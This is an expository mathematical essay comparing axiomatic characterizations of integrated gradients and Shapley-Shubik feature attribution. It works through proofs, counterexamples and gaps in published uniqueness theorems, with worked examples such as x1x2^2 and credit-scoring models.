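| Input value of $x_2$ | IG | Power path | Serial path |
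|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.4, 0.1) | (0.375, 0.125) |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| 2 | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.1, 0.4) | (0.125, 0.375) |

With these two methods, the more important feature is whichever one has the larger number attached to it.

ASI alone doesn't require a straight line. Sun and Sundararajan show that a path method satisfies it if the method fixes one path from $(0,\dots,0)$ to $(1,\dots,1)$ and stretches it to fit each baseline and input. For example, the path $(t,t^2)$ stretched in this way satisfies ASI but breaks symmetry, because it gives attributions of $(1/3,\,2/3)$ for $x_1x_2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. ASI makes the shape of the path independent of how much each variable changes, and symmetry then determines that shape.

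### Proof that only the straight line is left

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that integrated gradients (IG) is the only monotone path method that preserves symmetry and satisfies affine scale invariance (ASI). Their result covers networks of smooth layers and ReLUs, wherever IG is defined.

Start with a problem in which every feature goes from 0 to 1, so that all features tie. Suppose that at some moment feature $i$ is ahead of feature $j$. Take the longest interval around that moment during which $i$ stays ahead. The path is continuous, so the two features are level at both ends of the interval, with a common value $a$ at the start and $b$ at the end. Now consider the model

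$$F(x)=\begin{cases}a^2 & \text{if } x_ix_j\le a^2,\\ x_ix_j & \text{if } a^2\le x_ix_j\le b^2,\\ b^2 & \text{if } x_ix_j\ge b^2.\end{cases}$$

Swapping $x_i$ and $x_j$ leaves it unchanged, so symmetry demands equal attributions. Because the path is monotone, both features are at most $a$ before the interval and at least $b$ after it. The output therefore changes only during the interval, where the slope in each feature is the value of the other. Writing the integrals over the interval,

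$$A_i=\int\gamma_j\,d\gamma_i<\int\gamma_i\,d\gamma_i=\frac{b^2-a^2}{2},\qquad A_j=\int\gamma_i\,d\gamma_j>\int\gamma_j\,d\gamma_j=\frac{b^2-a^2}{2}.$$

The feature that is behind gets more credit, which contradicts symmetry. So no feature is ever ahead of another, and the path is the diagonal. The speed along the diagonal doesn't affect the integrals.

The cut-offs at $a^2$ and $b^2$ are necessary because the plain product $x_1x_2$ can give equal attributions even when the path isn't the diagonal. As Lerma and Lucas illustrate, the attribution to $x_1$ for this product is the area under the path, and the attribution to $x_2$ is the area above it. A path that goes from $(0,0)$ to $(1/2,0)$, up to $(1/2,1)$ and across to $(1,1)$ splits the square into equal areas, so the attributions are $(1/2,\,1/2)$. This path crosses the diagonal at $(1/2,1/2)$, where the product is $1/4$. If the product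 is capped at $1/4$, only the part of the path before the crossing contributes, and the attributions become $(0,\,1/4)$.

For any other problem, ASI does the rest. A feature that doesn't change stays constant on a monotone path and gets zero, as it does under IG. If only one feature changes, completeness gives it the whole change in output. If several change, rescale each one so that it runs from 0 to 1. ASI guarantees that the attributions stay the same, and the path in the new units is the diagonal. The rescaled model's slope in feature $i$ is $d_i$ times the original slope at the corresponding point, $x'+t\,d$. Therefore

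$$A_i(x,x',F)=\int_0^1 d_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x'+t\,d)\,dt=\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x',F).$$

The 2017 proof had only the first half of this argument. It computed attributions for a baseline of all zeros and an input of all ones, but did not connect that case to other baselines and inputs. Its test function was also faulty, because it was defined as 0 if either feature was at most $a$ and as $(b-a)^2$ if either was at least $b$, and both conditions can hold at once.

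The theorem must allow $c$ to be negative to single out IG. Sun and Sundararajan allow only positive multipliers, and another path also satisfies their version of the conditions. That path is the straight line if all features move in the same direction, and otherwise it moves the rising features first and then the falling ones. For $x_1x_2$ from $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$, it gives $(1,-1)$, while IG gives $(1/2,-1/2)$. Allowing negative multipliers excludes this path, and it is reasonable to allow them because a lender may record either the fraction of a loan repaid or the fraction still owed, and the choice shouldn't affect the explanation.

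The other condition is that the path be monotone. With two features, consider a path that goes from baseline to input along one pair of edges, returns along the diagonal, goes out along the other pair of edges, returns along the diagonal again, and then follows the diagonal to the input. Its attributions are twice the Shapley-Shubik attributions, minus the IG attributions, so it satisfies both axioms. For $x_1x_2^2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ it gives $(2/3,\,1/3)$. NDP excludes this path because the model $2x_2+x_1x_2(1-x_2)$ never decreases in either feature on the unit square, yet $x_1$ gets $-1/6$.

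### Why only one path?

Shapley-Shubik satisfies both axioms. It evaluates the model only at combinations of baseline and input values, and changing the units relabels those values without changing the model's outputs. Every weighted average of Shapley-Shubik and IG also satisfies both axioms. The theorem excludes these methods because it applies only to single-path methods, so IG's uniqueness depends on this restriction as well as on the two axioms.

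Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify using a single path on the grounds that averaging over several paths takes more computation. This is a strong reason to use IG for an image with thousands of pixels, but it is not evidence that IG divides credit more accurately, and it no longer applies when the model has few features. The theorem excludes Shapley-Shubik even for these models, although exact Shapley-Shubik attributions for ten features need only 1,024 evaluations of the model, which a computer can usually do in moments.

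Limiting computation also does not always require a single path. With two features, averaging the attributions from the curves $(t,t^2)$ and $(t^2,t)$ takes about twice as much computation as IG. The average is symmetric and satisfies ASI. For $x_1x_2^2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, it gives $x_1$ a credit of 0.35, while IG gives 1/3. The difference in computation does not seem to explain why 0.35 would be a worse answer.

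A better reason to avoid Shapley-Shubik is that it relies on unrealistic mixtures of input and baseline. This matters for explanation because a model's behaviour on the mixtures may have little to do with how it handles photographs. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that, with a black baseline, IG instead passes through dimmer versions of the photograph. But this is only a reason to prefer paths near the diagonal, and an average of several such paths would do equally well.

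A single path sometimes makes sense in itself. For example, one application in Sun and Sundararajan is the week-to-week change in an advertiser's spending, which is the number of clicks times the cost per click. Clicks and costs followed one actual path between the two weeks. But that path need not have been straight, and someone who knew it would have little reason to rely on symmetry or ASI.

### Where unit invariance matters

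ASI is most convincing when the features measure different kinds of things. Sun and Sundararajan mention advertising prices, which a company may quote per thousand or per million views, and basketball accuracy, which may be a percentage or a fraction. Some physical quantities, such as the Reynolds number of a fluid, have no natural zero point for the attribution to preserve. Xu and colleagues defend the axiom for machine learning generally, arguing that the signal usually lies in how the features vary with the outcome, a relationship that a change of units doesn't alter.

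The same reasoning seems to support a stronger requirement than ASI. Chemists describe acidity by concentration or by pH, which is a logarithm, and that choice is also a convention. Koster reports an argument by the economist Yves Sprumont that cost shares should stay the same under any increasing change of scale, linear or not. Shapley-Shubik meets this requirement, but the Aumann-Shapley method, IG's counterpart, does not. For instance, replacing the second feature in $x_1x_2^2$ by its square turns the model into a plain product. For the input $(1,1)$, this changes IG's attributions from $(1/3,\,2/3)$ to $(1/2,\,1/2)$, while Shapley-Shubik gives $(1/2,\,1/2)$ both times. Anyone who wants attributions to be independent of measurement conventions therefore has a reason to prefer Shapley-Shubik. To defend IG, one has to argue that equal steps on the chosen scale are meaningful, and that moving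 along it at constant speed is therefore meaningful too.

ASI has almost no motivation for the pixels of a grey-scale image, because they all share one scale. An engineer might convert all of them from 0–255 to 0–1, but that justifies only invariance to a common conversion, which is much weaker than the full ASI the theorem needs. The power path and the serial path both satisfy this weaker axiom, because their shapes depend only on the ratios between the features' changes. Colour images are a partial exception, since engineers often rescale the red, green and blue channels separately.

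Xu and colleagues object that symmetry ignores where the two features are in an image, and they think the axiom makes sense only for inputs without geometry. An image classifier hardly ever has two pixels that can be swapped in every picture without changing the score, so the axiom rarely applies to the model under study. It constrains the method through artificial models, such as the capped product in the proof.

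For a photograph with a black baseline, the serial path brightens every pixel at the same rate until it reaches its final value, so the intermediate pictures look like the original with its bright areas flattened. The intermediate pictures in IG are dimmed copies of the original, which keep the relative brightness of its parts. These may well be better for testing a classifier, but the reason concerns images and is not part of either axiom.

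## Proportionality when only the total matters

Symmetry and ASI exclude Shapley-Shubik only if the choice is limited to single paths, but proportionality excludes it without that restriction. The axiom concerns models that depend only on the total of the features. If the baseline is zero and $F(x)=g(x_1+\dots+x_n)$ for some function $g$, then

$$A_i(x,0,F)=c\,x_i\quad\text{for every feature } i.$$

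The number $c$ may depend on the model and the input, but it is the same for every feature. By completeness, $c$ equals the change in output divided by the total, as long as the total is not zero.

The axiom comes from cost sharing, where Friedman and Moulin call it average cost pricing for homogeneous goods. When the cost depends only on the total quantity, everyone pays the same price per unit. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain it with an example about investors. If the return depends only on the total invested, each investor's payout should be proportional to the amount they put in.

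Suppose two investors put 3 and 1 into a fund that pays out the cube of the total, so $F=(x_1+x_2)^3$ and the payout is 64. Proportionality credits each unit invested with 16, so the investors get 48 and 16. IG gives the same split because the two partial derivatives of $F$ are equal everywhere, which makes each investor's share proportional to the amount invested. Shapley-Shubik averages what each investor adds by coming first and by coming second. The larger investor adds 27 or 63 and gets 45, while the smaller adds 1 or 37 and gets 19.

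The Shapley-Shubik answer depends on how investors divide their money among accounts. If the larger investor opens three accounts and puts 1 in each, the fund has four interchangeable accounts that get 16 each, so the investor collects 48 instead of 45. Under proportionality, an investor gains nothing by opening more accounts.

*The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms* (Samet and Tauman, 1982) contains an older version of the axiom, called consistency. Its example is a factory that makes red and blue cars at the same cost. Red and blue cars should then have the same price, and it should equal the price the factory would get by counting all its cars as one product. Consistency is slightly stronger than proportionality because it also compares problems with different numbers of products, but proportionality and completeness together imply it.

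### The claim of 2020

Sundararajan and Najmi claimed that IG is the only method that satisfies linearity, dummy, ASI, proportionality and symmetry. They relied on Friedman and Moulin's theorem that the Aumann-Shapley method is the only cost-sharing method that is additive in the cost function and satisfies dummy, scale invariance and average cost pricing for homogeneous goods.

Sundararajan and Najmi proposed extending the cost-sharing theorem to models by reducing models to cost functions. They use ASI to move the baseline to zero and make every input value non-negative. They then add a steep linear function, as in the proof of the NDP theorem, to write the model as the difference between two non-decreasing functions. By linearity, the model's attributions are the difference between the attributions of these two functions. Both functions are valid cost functions, so the cost-sharing theorem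 seems to apply to each.

Although the cost functions are legitimate, the method may not be. Lundstrom and colleagues refuted the reduction with a method for one-feature models that returns $F(x')-F(x)$, the output at the baseline minus the output at the input. This method satisfies linearity and ASI, but it never gives a positive share of a non-decreasing cost, so a theorem about non-negative cost shares doesn't apply to it.

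With one feature, this method is IG with the sign reversed. Sign-reversed IG is also a counterexample to the uniqueness claim for any number of features, because it satisfies every axiom on the 2020 list, which leaves out completeness. The omission looks accidental, since Sundararajan and Najmi include completeness, under the name efficiency, when they quote the cost-sharing theorem for Shapley-Shubik, but drop it from the corollaries for both methods.

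Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the reduction by adding NDP, which guarantees that both non-decreasing functions get non-negative attributions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then proved that a method satisfies linearity, ASI, completeness, NDP and proportionality if and only if it is IG. The theorem applies to networks of smooth layers and ReLUs wherever IG exists. It covers every rule that assigns numbers to features, so the straight-line path follows from the axioms instead of being assumed. Symmetry and dummy are no longer among the axioms.

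The printed proof has a gap. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restrict the method to non-decreasing costs with a zero baseline, and cite Friedman and Moulin for the claim that, among complete methods with no negative shares, only IG satisfies proportionality and ASI. But Friedman and Moulin's theorem also assumes additivity and dummy, and without additivity the claim is false, as a hybrid method described below shows. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn could have added linearity at this step, since it is one of their axioms, but a complete proof has to derive dummy, which is not one of them. Their theorem is still true, and there is a more direct way to see why.

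### From weighted sums to polynomials

Consider a model that depends only on a weighted sum of the features, $F(x)=g(w_1x_1+\dots+w_nx_n)$, where no weight is zero. Measure each feature in new units, $z_i=w_i(x_i-x'_i)$. In these units the baseline is zero and the model depends only on $z_1+\dots+z_n$, so proportionality applies. ASI guarantees that the attributions are the same in the old units. With $d_i=x_i-x'_i$ as before, completeness then gives

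$$A_i(x,x',F)=\frac{w_id_i}{\sum_j w_jd_j}\,\big(F(x)-F(x')\big),$$

provided that the weighted sum changes between baseline and input. Each feature's share is proportional to its weight times its change. IG agrees, because the slope in feature $i$ is $w_i$ times a factor that all the features have in common.

Powers of weighted sums, which are models of this kind, can be combined to build every polynomial. With two features and degree $m$, the expansions of $(x_1+kx_2)^m$ for $m+1$ different values of $k$ are linearly independent, so some linear combination of them produces any term of that degree. Because there are many values of $k$ to choose from, we can avoid those that give zero weights or weighted sums that do not change. The same method works for more features.

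The running example needs only three cubes:

$$x_1x_2^2=\frac{-5\,(x_1+x_2)^3+4\,(x_1+2x_2)^3+(x_1-3x_2)^3}{60}.$$

From $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the formula for weighted sums gives the credit for each cube, and linearity combines them:

| Model | Change in output | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1+x_2)^3$ | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| $(x_1+2x_2)^3$ | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| $(x_1-3x_2)^3$ | −8 | 4 | −12 |
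| $x_1x_2^2$ | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

For example, the last row for $x_1$ is $(-5\cdot4+4\cdot9+4)/60=1/3$. This is the IG value, and the calculation does not use a path. Since IG also satisfies all the axioms used here, the same calculation gives the IG value for every polynomial.

Dummy follows from the other axioms, because a method that equals IG on polynomials must give zero attribution to any feature that a polynomial does not depend on. Haimanko (2001), in *Cost sharing*, gives a more direct argument for the version with consistency. Suppose the cost does not depend on some product, and the product is split into two varieties, with a unit of one counting as 0.3 units of the original and a unit of the other as 0.7. The cost depends on neither variety, so they are interchangeable and must have equal prices. But consistency and unit invariance make their prices 0.3 and 0.7 times the original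 price, so the original price must be zero.

The argument now uses NDP for the first time, to extend the result from polynomials to other smooth models. NDP implies that the attributions of any such model lie between those of polynomials with nearly the same slopes. Samet and Tauman combined powers of weighted sums with a positivity axiom in the same way for costs in 1982.

### Dropping one axiom at a time

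For all but one of the five axioms, it is easy to write down a method that satisfies the other four and differs from IG on the running example:

| Axiom dropped | Method that gets in | Credit for $x_1x_2^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | Shapley-Shubik | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Completeness | twice IG | (2/3, 4/3) |
| ASI | average of two curves bowed to opposite sides of the line | (2/5, 3/5) |
| Linearity | IG for models of a weighted sum, Shapley-Shubik for all others | (1/2, 1/2) |

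Proportionality also excludes methods much closer to IG. Averaging the attributions along the curves $(t,t^2)$ and $(t^2,t)$, scaled to fit the input, satisfies the other four axioms. In the fund example, the investors get 47.7 and 16.3 instead of 48 and 16. The theorem requires exact proportions, though an investor who might object to getting 45 would probably have little objection to 47.7.

Samet and Tauman show that without completeness, their other axioms are satisfied by exactly the methods that take a weighted sum of the slopes along the straight line, with any non-negative weights. For example, equal weights that add up to 2 give twice IG. A weight of 1 on the last point and 0 elsewhere gives the slope at the input times the distance, which economists call marginal cost pricing.

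They also show that a small change to the axioms singles out marginal cost pricing instead. Suppose a price must be non-negative whenever the cost is non-decreasing near the quantities produced, even if it falls elsewhere. Then only constant multiples of marginal cost pricing remain, and requiring a price of 1 for the cost function $x$ sets the constant to 1. So the simple slope method that IG was meant to replace also has a uniqueness theorem, from nearly the same axioms.

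The example without ASI takes a little more work. With two features, let $b$ be the smaller of $|d_1|$ and $|d_2|$, and take the two curves

$$\gamma^{\pm}(t)=x'+t\,d\pm b\,t(1-t)\,(1,-1).$$

At every $t$, the bow adds to one feature exactly what it subtracts from the other, so the total is the same on both curves as on the straight line. A model that depends only on the total therefore has the same slopes on all three paths. The bows cancel in the average, so the attributions equal IG's. NDP also holds because both curves are monotone.

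For $x_1x_2^2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the curves are $(2t-t^2,\,t^2)$ and its mirror image. They give $x_1$ credits of $1/15$ and $11/15$, which average to $2/5$. If we measure $x_2$ in a unit half as large, the credit for $x_1$ drops to about 0.36. Proportionality cannot exclude this method by itself, because it covers only plain sums. ASI extends proportionality to all weighted sums, and the method fails this extended condition.

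The hybrid in the last row of the table is contrived, but it shows how little proportionality covers without linearity. Economists have also proposed a more serious non-linear rival. Wang (2002), in *Proportionally adjusted marginal pricing method to share joint costs*, starts from marginal cost pricing and rescales the shares so that they add up to the total cost:

$$A_i(x,F)=\frac{x_i\,\partial F/\partial x_i(x)}{\sum_j x_j\,\partial F/\partial x_j(x)}\;F(x).$$

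For $x_1x_2^2$, the rescaled method agrees with IG. For the cost $x_1+x_2^2$ and demands $(1,1)$, IG charges each participant 1, while the rescaled method charges $2/3$ and $4/3$. The first participant adds exactly 1 to the cost whatever the other does, but the rescaled method charges them only $2/3$.

Wang proves that this is the only method that satisfies proportionality, scale invariance and local independence for costs that always rise with each demand. Under local independence, the shares may depend only on the cost and its slopes at the actual demands. The derivation for IG combines many powers of weighted sums, while Wang's proof uses a single one that matches the cost and its slopes at the actual demands. Proportionality can therefore lead to IG or to a different method, depending on whether it is combined with linearity or local independence. Someone who cares about the whole path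 from baseline to input will reject local independence, since it ignores everything before the end point.

Without the remaining axiom, NDP, a method must still equal IG on every polynomial, but it can differ on other models. For example, the model $e^{x_1x_2^2}$ is not a finite sum of models that each depend on a weighted sum. By linear algebra, there is therefore a method that equals IG on all such finite sums but moves one unit of credit from one feature to the other for this model. The argument gives no formula for such a method, so nobody is likely to use one by accident. In practice, NDP matters much less here than it did in the theorem about averages of monotone paths.

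### Do the features add up to anything?

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality at first seems more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models, and that whether it is appropriate depends on the application. They note that it can fail even among investors, when people contribute different kinds of things. A model's features are usually of different kinds. For example, adding a borrower's age to their income gives a meaningless number, so no lender would build a model on that sum.

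Sundararajan and Najmi defend proportionality only briefly. For the cube of a sum with input $(5,1)$, IG gives 180 and 36 while Shapley-Shubik gives 170 and 46, and they find the 5-to-1 split "a bit more principled". They rely more on the fact that IG's path, which the axiom requires, passes through dimmed versions of a photograph. But anyone who wants dimmed photographs can choose that path directly, without accepting proportionality.

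A better argument for proportionality applies when the features really are parts of one quantity. For example, a bank might record a customer's spending in one column or in twelve monthly ones, and a model might use only the yearly total. Proportionality gives the year's spending the same total credit in both cases. Under Shapley-Shubik, that credit can depend on the number of columns, just as the investor's payout depended on the number of accounts.

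Weighted sums are also much more common than plain ones. Logistic regression, a standard model for credit scoring, adds up weighted features to get a score and converts the score into a probability with an S-shaped curve. Suppose missed payments add 3 to a borrower's score and a short credit history adds 1, which takes the score from −2 to 2. The probability of default rises from 12% to 88%. IG divides this increase in the same 3-to-1 ratio, giving about 57 percentage points to missed payments and 19 to the short credit history. A point of score has the same effect wherever it comes from, so it seems fair to give every point the same credit.

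Shapley-Shubik gives about 61 and 15 points. The 61 is the effect of removing the missed payments, which would lower the score to −1 and the probability to 27%. A borrower who wants to know how much the missed payments mattered may well prefer that number to IG's 57, which doesn't correspond to removing anything. Proportionality is a reasonable choice for this model, but not the only one.

Neural networks are built from weighted sums as well. A network with one hidden layer computes

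$$F(x)=\sum_k a_k\,\sigma\big(w_{k1}x_1+\dots+w_{kn}x_n+b_k\big),$$

where each term is one neuron and $\sigma$ is a fixed function such as ReLU. Every term is a model of a weighted sum. If no weight is zero and each neuron's weighted sum changes between baseline and input, the formula for weighted sums gives the attributions of every neuron, and linearity adds them up. The result is IG, without polynomials, NDP or even an integral. This is the best case for the axiom, because the sums in the derivation are ones that the network actually computes.

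The case is weaker for deep networks. A neuron in the second layer adds up the outputs of other neurons, so proportionality would at most determine how to divide its change among those neurons, not among the features. DeepLIFT, an attribution method slightly older than IG, roughly applies the rule one layer at a time, and the 2017 IG paper showed that DeepLIFT breaks implementation invariance. For a deep network, the theorem instead derives the features' credit from polynomials like the three cubes above. A user who accepts a 1-to-2 split for $(x_1+2x_2)^3$ may still wonder why this should determine the credit for a network that contains no such cube. It does because linearity extends a mild assumption about simple models to an exact attribution for all models.

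Friedman and Moulin show that an additive method that satisfies dummy cannot satisfy both proportionality and demand monotonicity, the requirement that a participant's share never fall as that participant's demand grows. Suppose a bank lends the smaller of a borrower's income and collateral, in suitable units, and the collateral is 1. With an income of 0.9, the loan is 0.9 and IG gives all the credit to income. If the income rises to 1.1, the loan rises to 1, but IG now gives all the credit to collateral. Under Shapley-Shubik, the credit for income rises from 0.45 to 0.5.

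IG's explanation is defensible, because at the higher income only the collateral limits the loan. But a borrower who earns more and then reads that income no longer counts could fairly call the explanation perverse. Sundararajan and Najmi characterize Shapley-Shubik by replacing proportionality with demand monotonicity and keeping the other axioms. To choose IG on these grounds, a lender has to care more about giving equal credit per point of score than about never reducing a feature's credit when its value rises.

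## Comparing slopes across features

Demand monotonicity compares different inputs to the same model, while another kind of monotonicity compares two models at the same baseline and input. If a feature's slope is never higher in the first model than in the second, its credit per unit of change shouldn't be higher in the first either. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend this comparison to two different features, and the extended axiom singles out IG.

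With $d_i=x_i-x'_i$ as before, the attribution per unit of change is $A_i/d_i$, which in cost sharing is the price of one unit. Monotonicity requires, for a feature that changes,

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\le\frac{\partial G}{\partial x_i}\ \text{ throughout the box}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\frac{A_i(x,x',F)}{d_i}\le\frac{A_i(x,x',G)}{d_i},$$

where the box again contains all points between baseline and input. Symmetric monotonicity requires the same for any two features $i$ and $j$ that both change:

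$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\le\frac{\partial G}{\partial x_j}\ \text{ throughout the box}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\frac{A_i(x,x',F)}{d_i}\le\frac{A_j(x,x',G)}{d_j}.$$

Both axioms add that a feature with $d_i=0$ gets zero.

Dividing by $d_i$ also corrects the order of attributions when a feature decreases. If a single feature goes from 1 to 0, the attributions for the models $x$ and $2x$ are $-1$ and $-2$, so the steeper model has the lower attribution. Dividing by $d_i = -1$ gives 1 and 2, which are the models' slopes.

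### Young's product managers

The idea comes from the economist Peyton Young. In *Producer Incentives in Cost Allocation* (1985), he considers a firm whose products share common facilities. The rule for dividing the cost can tempt product managers to change the production process to their own advantage. Young therefore wants a product's unit cost to fall when its marginal cost falls at every level of production. He proves that the Aumann-Shapley method is the only symmetric method that rewards efficiency in this way.

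Under Wang's rescaled marginal pricing, a manager can pay less after making production more expensive. Suppose two managers each make one unit and the total cost is $x_1+x_2$, so each pays 1. The first manager then switches to a process that costs $2.2x_1-x_1^2$. One unit now costs 1.2 instead of 1, but the slope at that output is only 0.2. Wang's method divides the total of 2.2 in proportion to the final slopes, so it charges the first manager 0.37 and the second 1.83. Monotonicity forbids this, because the second product's slope hasn't changed and so its price mustn't change either. The Aumann-Shapley method charges the first manager 1.2 and the second 1.

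Monotonicity is also desirable for models, for a similar reason. If a lender retrains a model so that a borrower's postcode has less effect everywhere, an auditor would be surprised to see the postcode's attribution rise.

This reasoning only supports comparing one feature with itself. Young's incentive argument also concerns one product before and after a change, and gives no reason to compare two different products. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain the one-feature axiom at some length, but introduce the comparison between features only as a similar principle that one can assert.

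### From one monomial to the next

On the running example, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, symmetric monotonicity gives the IG value almost at once. The slope of $x_1x_2^2$ in $x_1$ is $x_2^2$, which is also the slope of $x_2^3/3$ in $x_2$. Equal slopes satisfy the inequality in both directions, so the two attributions must be equal. The second model depends only on $x_2$, so dummy and completeness give $x_2$ its whole change in output:

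$$A_1\big(x_1x_2^2\big)=A_2\big(\tfrac13x_2^3\big)=\tfrac13,\qquad A_2\big(x_1x_2^2\big)=1-\tfrac13=\tfrac23 .$$

The same exchange works for any monomial, which is a product of powers of the features. The slope of $x_1^ax_2^b$ in $x_1$ is the slope in $x_2$ of

$$\frac{a}{b+1}\,x_1^{a-1}x_2^{b+1}.$$

Each exchange replaces one factor of $x_1$ with a factor of $x_2$, so after $a$ exchanges only a power of $x_2$ is left. For instance, the slope of $x_1^2x_2$ in $x_1$ is $2x_1x_2$, which is also the slope of $x_1x_2^2$ in $x_2$. The result above then gives $x_1$ a credit of 2/3 for $x_1^2x_2$. In general, $x_1$ gets the fraction $a/(a+b)$ of the change in output, which is the IG value.

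For more features, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn put the monomials in dictionary order of their exponents and consider the first one on which a method differs from IG. By completeness, the method and IG must disagree about at least two features, and both features must change, because each method gives zero to an unchanged feature. Replacing a factor of the earlier feature with a factor of the later one gives a monomial that comes sooner in the order, where the method already agrees with IG. The method must therefore agree with IG about the earlier feature on the original monomial too, which is a contradiction. Their printed proof always makes the exchange with the last feature, so it divides by zero if that feature doesn't change. Using the later of the two disputed features instead avoids this. For a non-zero baseline, the monomials are products of powers of $x_i-x'_i$.

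Linearity extends the result from monomials to polynomials, and the inequality in the axiom extends it to smooth models. For any smooth model $F$ and any $\varepsilon>0$, some polynomial $P$ has a slope in feature $i$ within $\varepsilon$ of the slope of $F$ throughout the box. The slope of $F$ therefore lies between the slopes of $P-\varepsilon x_i$ and $P+\varepsilon x_i$, so by the axiom the attribution per unit for $F$ lies between the attributions per unit for these two polynomials. Those are IG's, and the gap between them shrinks to zero with $\varepsilon$, so the attribution for $F$ is also IG's.

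This proves Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's theorem that IG is the only method that satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetric monotonicity. The theorem covers every rule that assigns numbers to features, provided the model is analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. They extend the theorem to networks with kinks either by adding NDP or by modifying symmetric monotonicity.

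### What the comparison between features adds

Plain monotonicity is not enough to single out integrated gradients, because every monotone path method satisfies it. On a monotone path, a feature's attribution per unit of change is an average of the model's slope in that feature along the path, weighted by how much the feature moves at each point. The weights are never negative and do not depend on the model, so if the slope is nowhere higher in one model than in another, the average is not higher either. Shapley-Shubik also satisfies plain monotonicity because it averages monotone path methods.

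Given completeness, linearity and dummy, plain monotonicity is equivalent to NDP. If a feature's slope in $F$ never exceeds its slope in $G$, then $G-F$ never falls as that feature rises. The one-feature version of NDP then gives the feature a non-negative attribution per unit for $G-F$, so by linearity its attribution per unit is no larger for $F$ than for $G$. Conversely, applying plain monotonicity to a non-decreasing model and the zero model gives NDP. The methods that satisfy plain monotonicity and the other three axioms are therefore exactly the averages of monotone path methods, which can give $x_1$ any credit from 0 to 1 on the running example.

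The table shows the credits from each method with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$.

| Method | $x_1$ in $x_1x_2^2$ | $x_1$ in $x_1x_2$ | $x_2$ in $x_2^3/3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| $x_1$ first | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| $x_2$ first | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Shapley-Shubik | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Plain monotonicity requires the first number in each row to be no greater than the second, since $x_2^2\le x_2$ on the unit square. All four methods satisfy this. Symmetric monotonicity requires the first and third numbers to be equal, which holds only for IG.

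Shapley-Shubik fails because it averages the same function, $x_2^2$, over different sets of points. For $x_1$ in the first model, it uses the two edges of the square along which $x_1$ changes, and $x_2^2$ is 0 on one and 1 on the other. For $x_2$ in the third model, it uses the edges along which $x_2$ changes, where $x_2^2$ takes every value from 0 to 1. IG averages $x_2^2$ along the diagonal in both cases. For a single path method, symmetric monotonicity requires the weights to be the same for every feature. All features must then have covered the same fraction of their distance at each moment, so the path is straight.

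### Which axioms does the theorem need?

The dummy axiom is redundant because it follows from linearity and symmetric monotonicity. By linearity, every feature gets zero attribution in the zero model. A feature that a model ignores has slope zero in that model, as it does in the zero model, so by symmetric monotonicity its attribution is zero in both.

Linearity is also redundant if the dummy axiom is kept. Young deliberately does not assume additivity, the part of linearity that concerns sums, although economists usually do. The model $x_1x_2+x_1x_2^2$ shows how additivity can be left out. Its slope in $x_1$ is $x_2+x_2^2$, which is also the slope in $x_2$ of the model $x_2^2/2+x_2^3/3$. Completeness and dummy give $x_2$ a credit of 5/6 in the second model, so $x_1$ gets 5/6 in the first. This equals the sum of the credits $x_1$ gets for the two terms, 1/2 and 1/3, although the calculation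 did not add attributions.

A similar argument covers all polynomials. Under symmetric monotonicity, the attribution per unit depends only on the slope as a function on the box, regardless of the feature or model. Integrating any polynomial $s$ in $x_1$, a feature that changes, gives a model whose slope in $x_1$ is $s$. This model's slopes in the other features have a lower degree in $x_2,\dots,x_n$ than $s$. If IG's values are already established for those slopes, completeness gives IG's value for $s$. The induction starts with slopes that involve only $x_1$, where the model ignores the other features and dummy applies.

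The theorem needs one of the two axioms. Moving from $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$ changes the features by $1$ and $-1$. A method could add $(1,-1)$ to the IG attributions for every model, which raises each feature's attribution per unit of change by 1 and leaves the total unchanged. This method would satisfy completeness and symmetric monotonicity, but it would give a constant model attributions of $(1,-1)$ instead of zeros.

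This can happen only when the changes sum to zero. In cost sharing, demands are never negative, so completeness and symmetric monotonicity imply dummy. When the cost is zero, all unit prices must be equal and the total bill must be zero, so every price is zero. This is why a theorem about costs can omit both linearity and dummy.

Completeness is essential. Without it, the slope at the input times the distance from the baseline would also satisfy the axioms, since comparing slopes everywhere includes comparing them at the input. The rule that unchanged features get zero is needed only when more than one feature is unchanged. If only one is, its zero follows from the rest of the axiom together with dummy and completeness. But if two pixels are black in both the input and the baseline, a method without the rule could give one a positive amount and the other an equal negative amount. Lundstrom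 and Razaviyayn justify the rule by continuity, because bounded slopes make a feature's attribution shrink to zero as its change does.

### Monotonicity also favours the rival

According to *The Aumann-Shapley prices* (1988), Young's theorem about costs was inspired by a similar one he had already proved for the Shapley value, the ancestor of Shapley-Shubik. The Shapley value divides the worth of a group among its members, using only what each possible coalition could earn. A member's marginal contribution to a coalition is the amount the coalition gains when the member joins. In *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, Young (1982) shows that only the Shapley value is symmetric, divides the whole amount and is strongly monotonic. Strong monotonicity means that if a member's marginal contributions are at least as large in one game as in another, the member's share is at least as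 large too.

Young (1985), in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*, recommends the Shapley value on this basis for cost allocation, where the underlying problem may change over time. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, finds it surprising that additivity follows from the other axioms. The result also matters for machine learning, where SHAP is popular partly because it satisfies a consistency axiom of this kind. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves that a restricted form of that axiom is equivalent to strong monotonicity.

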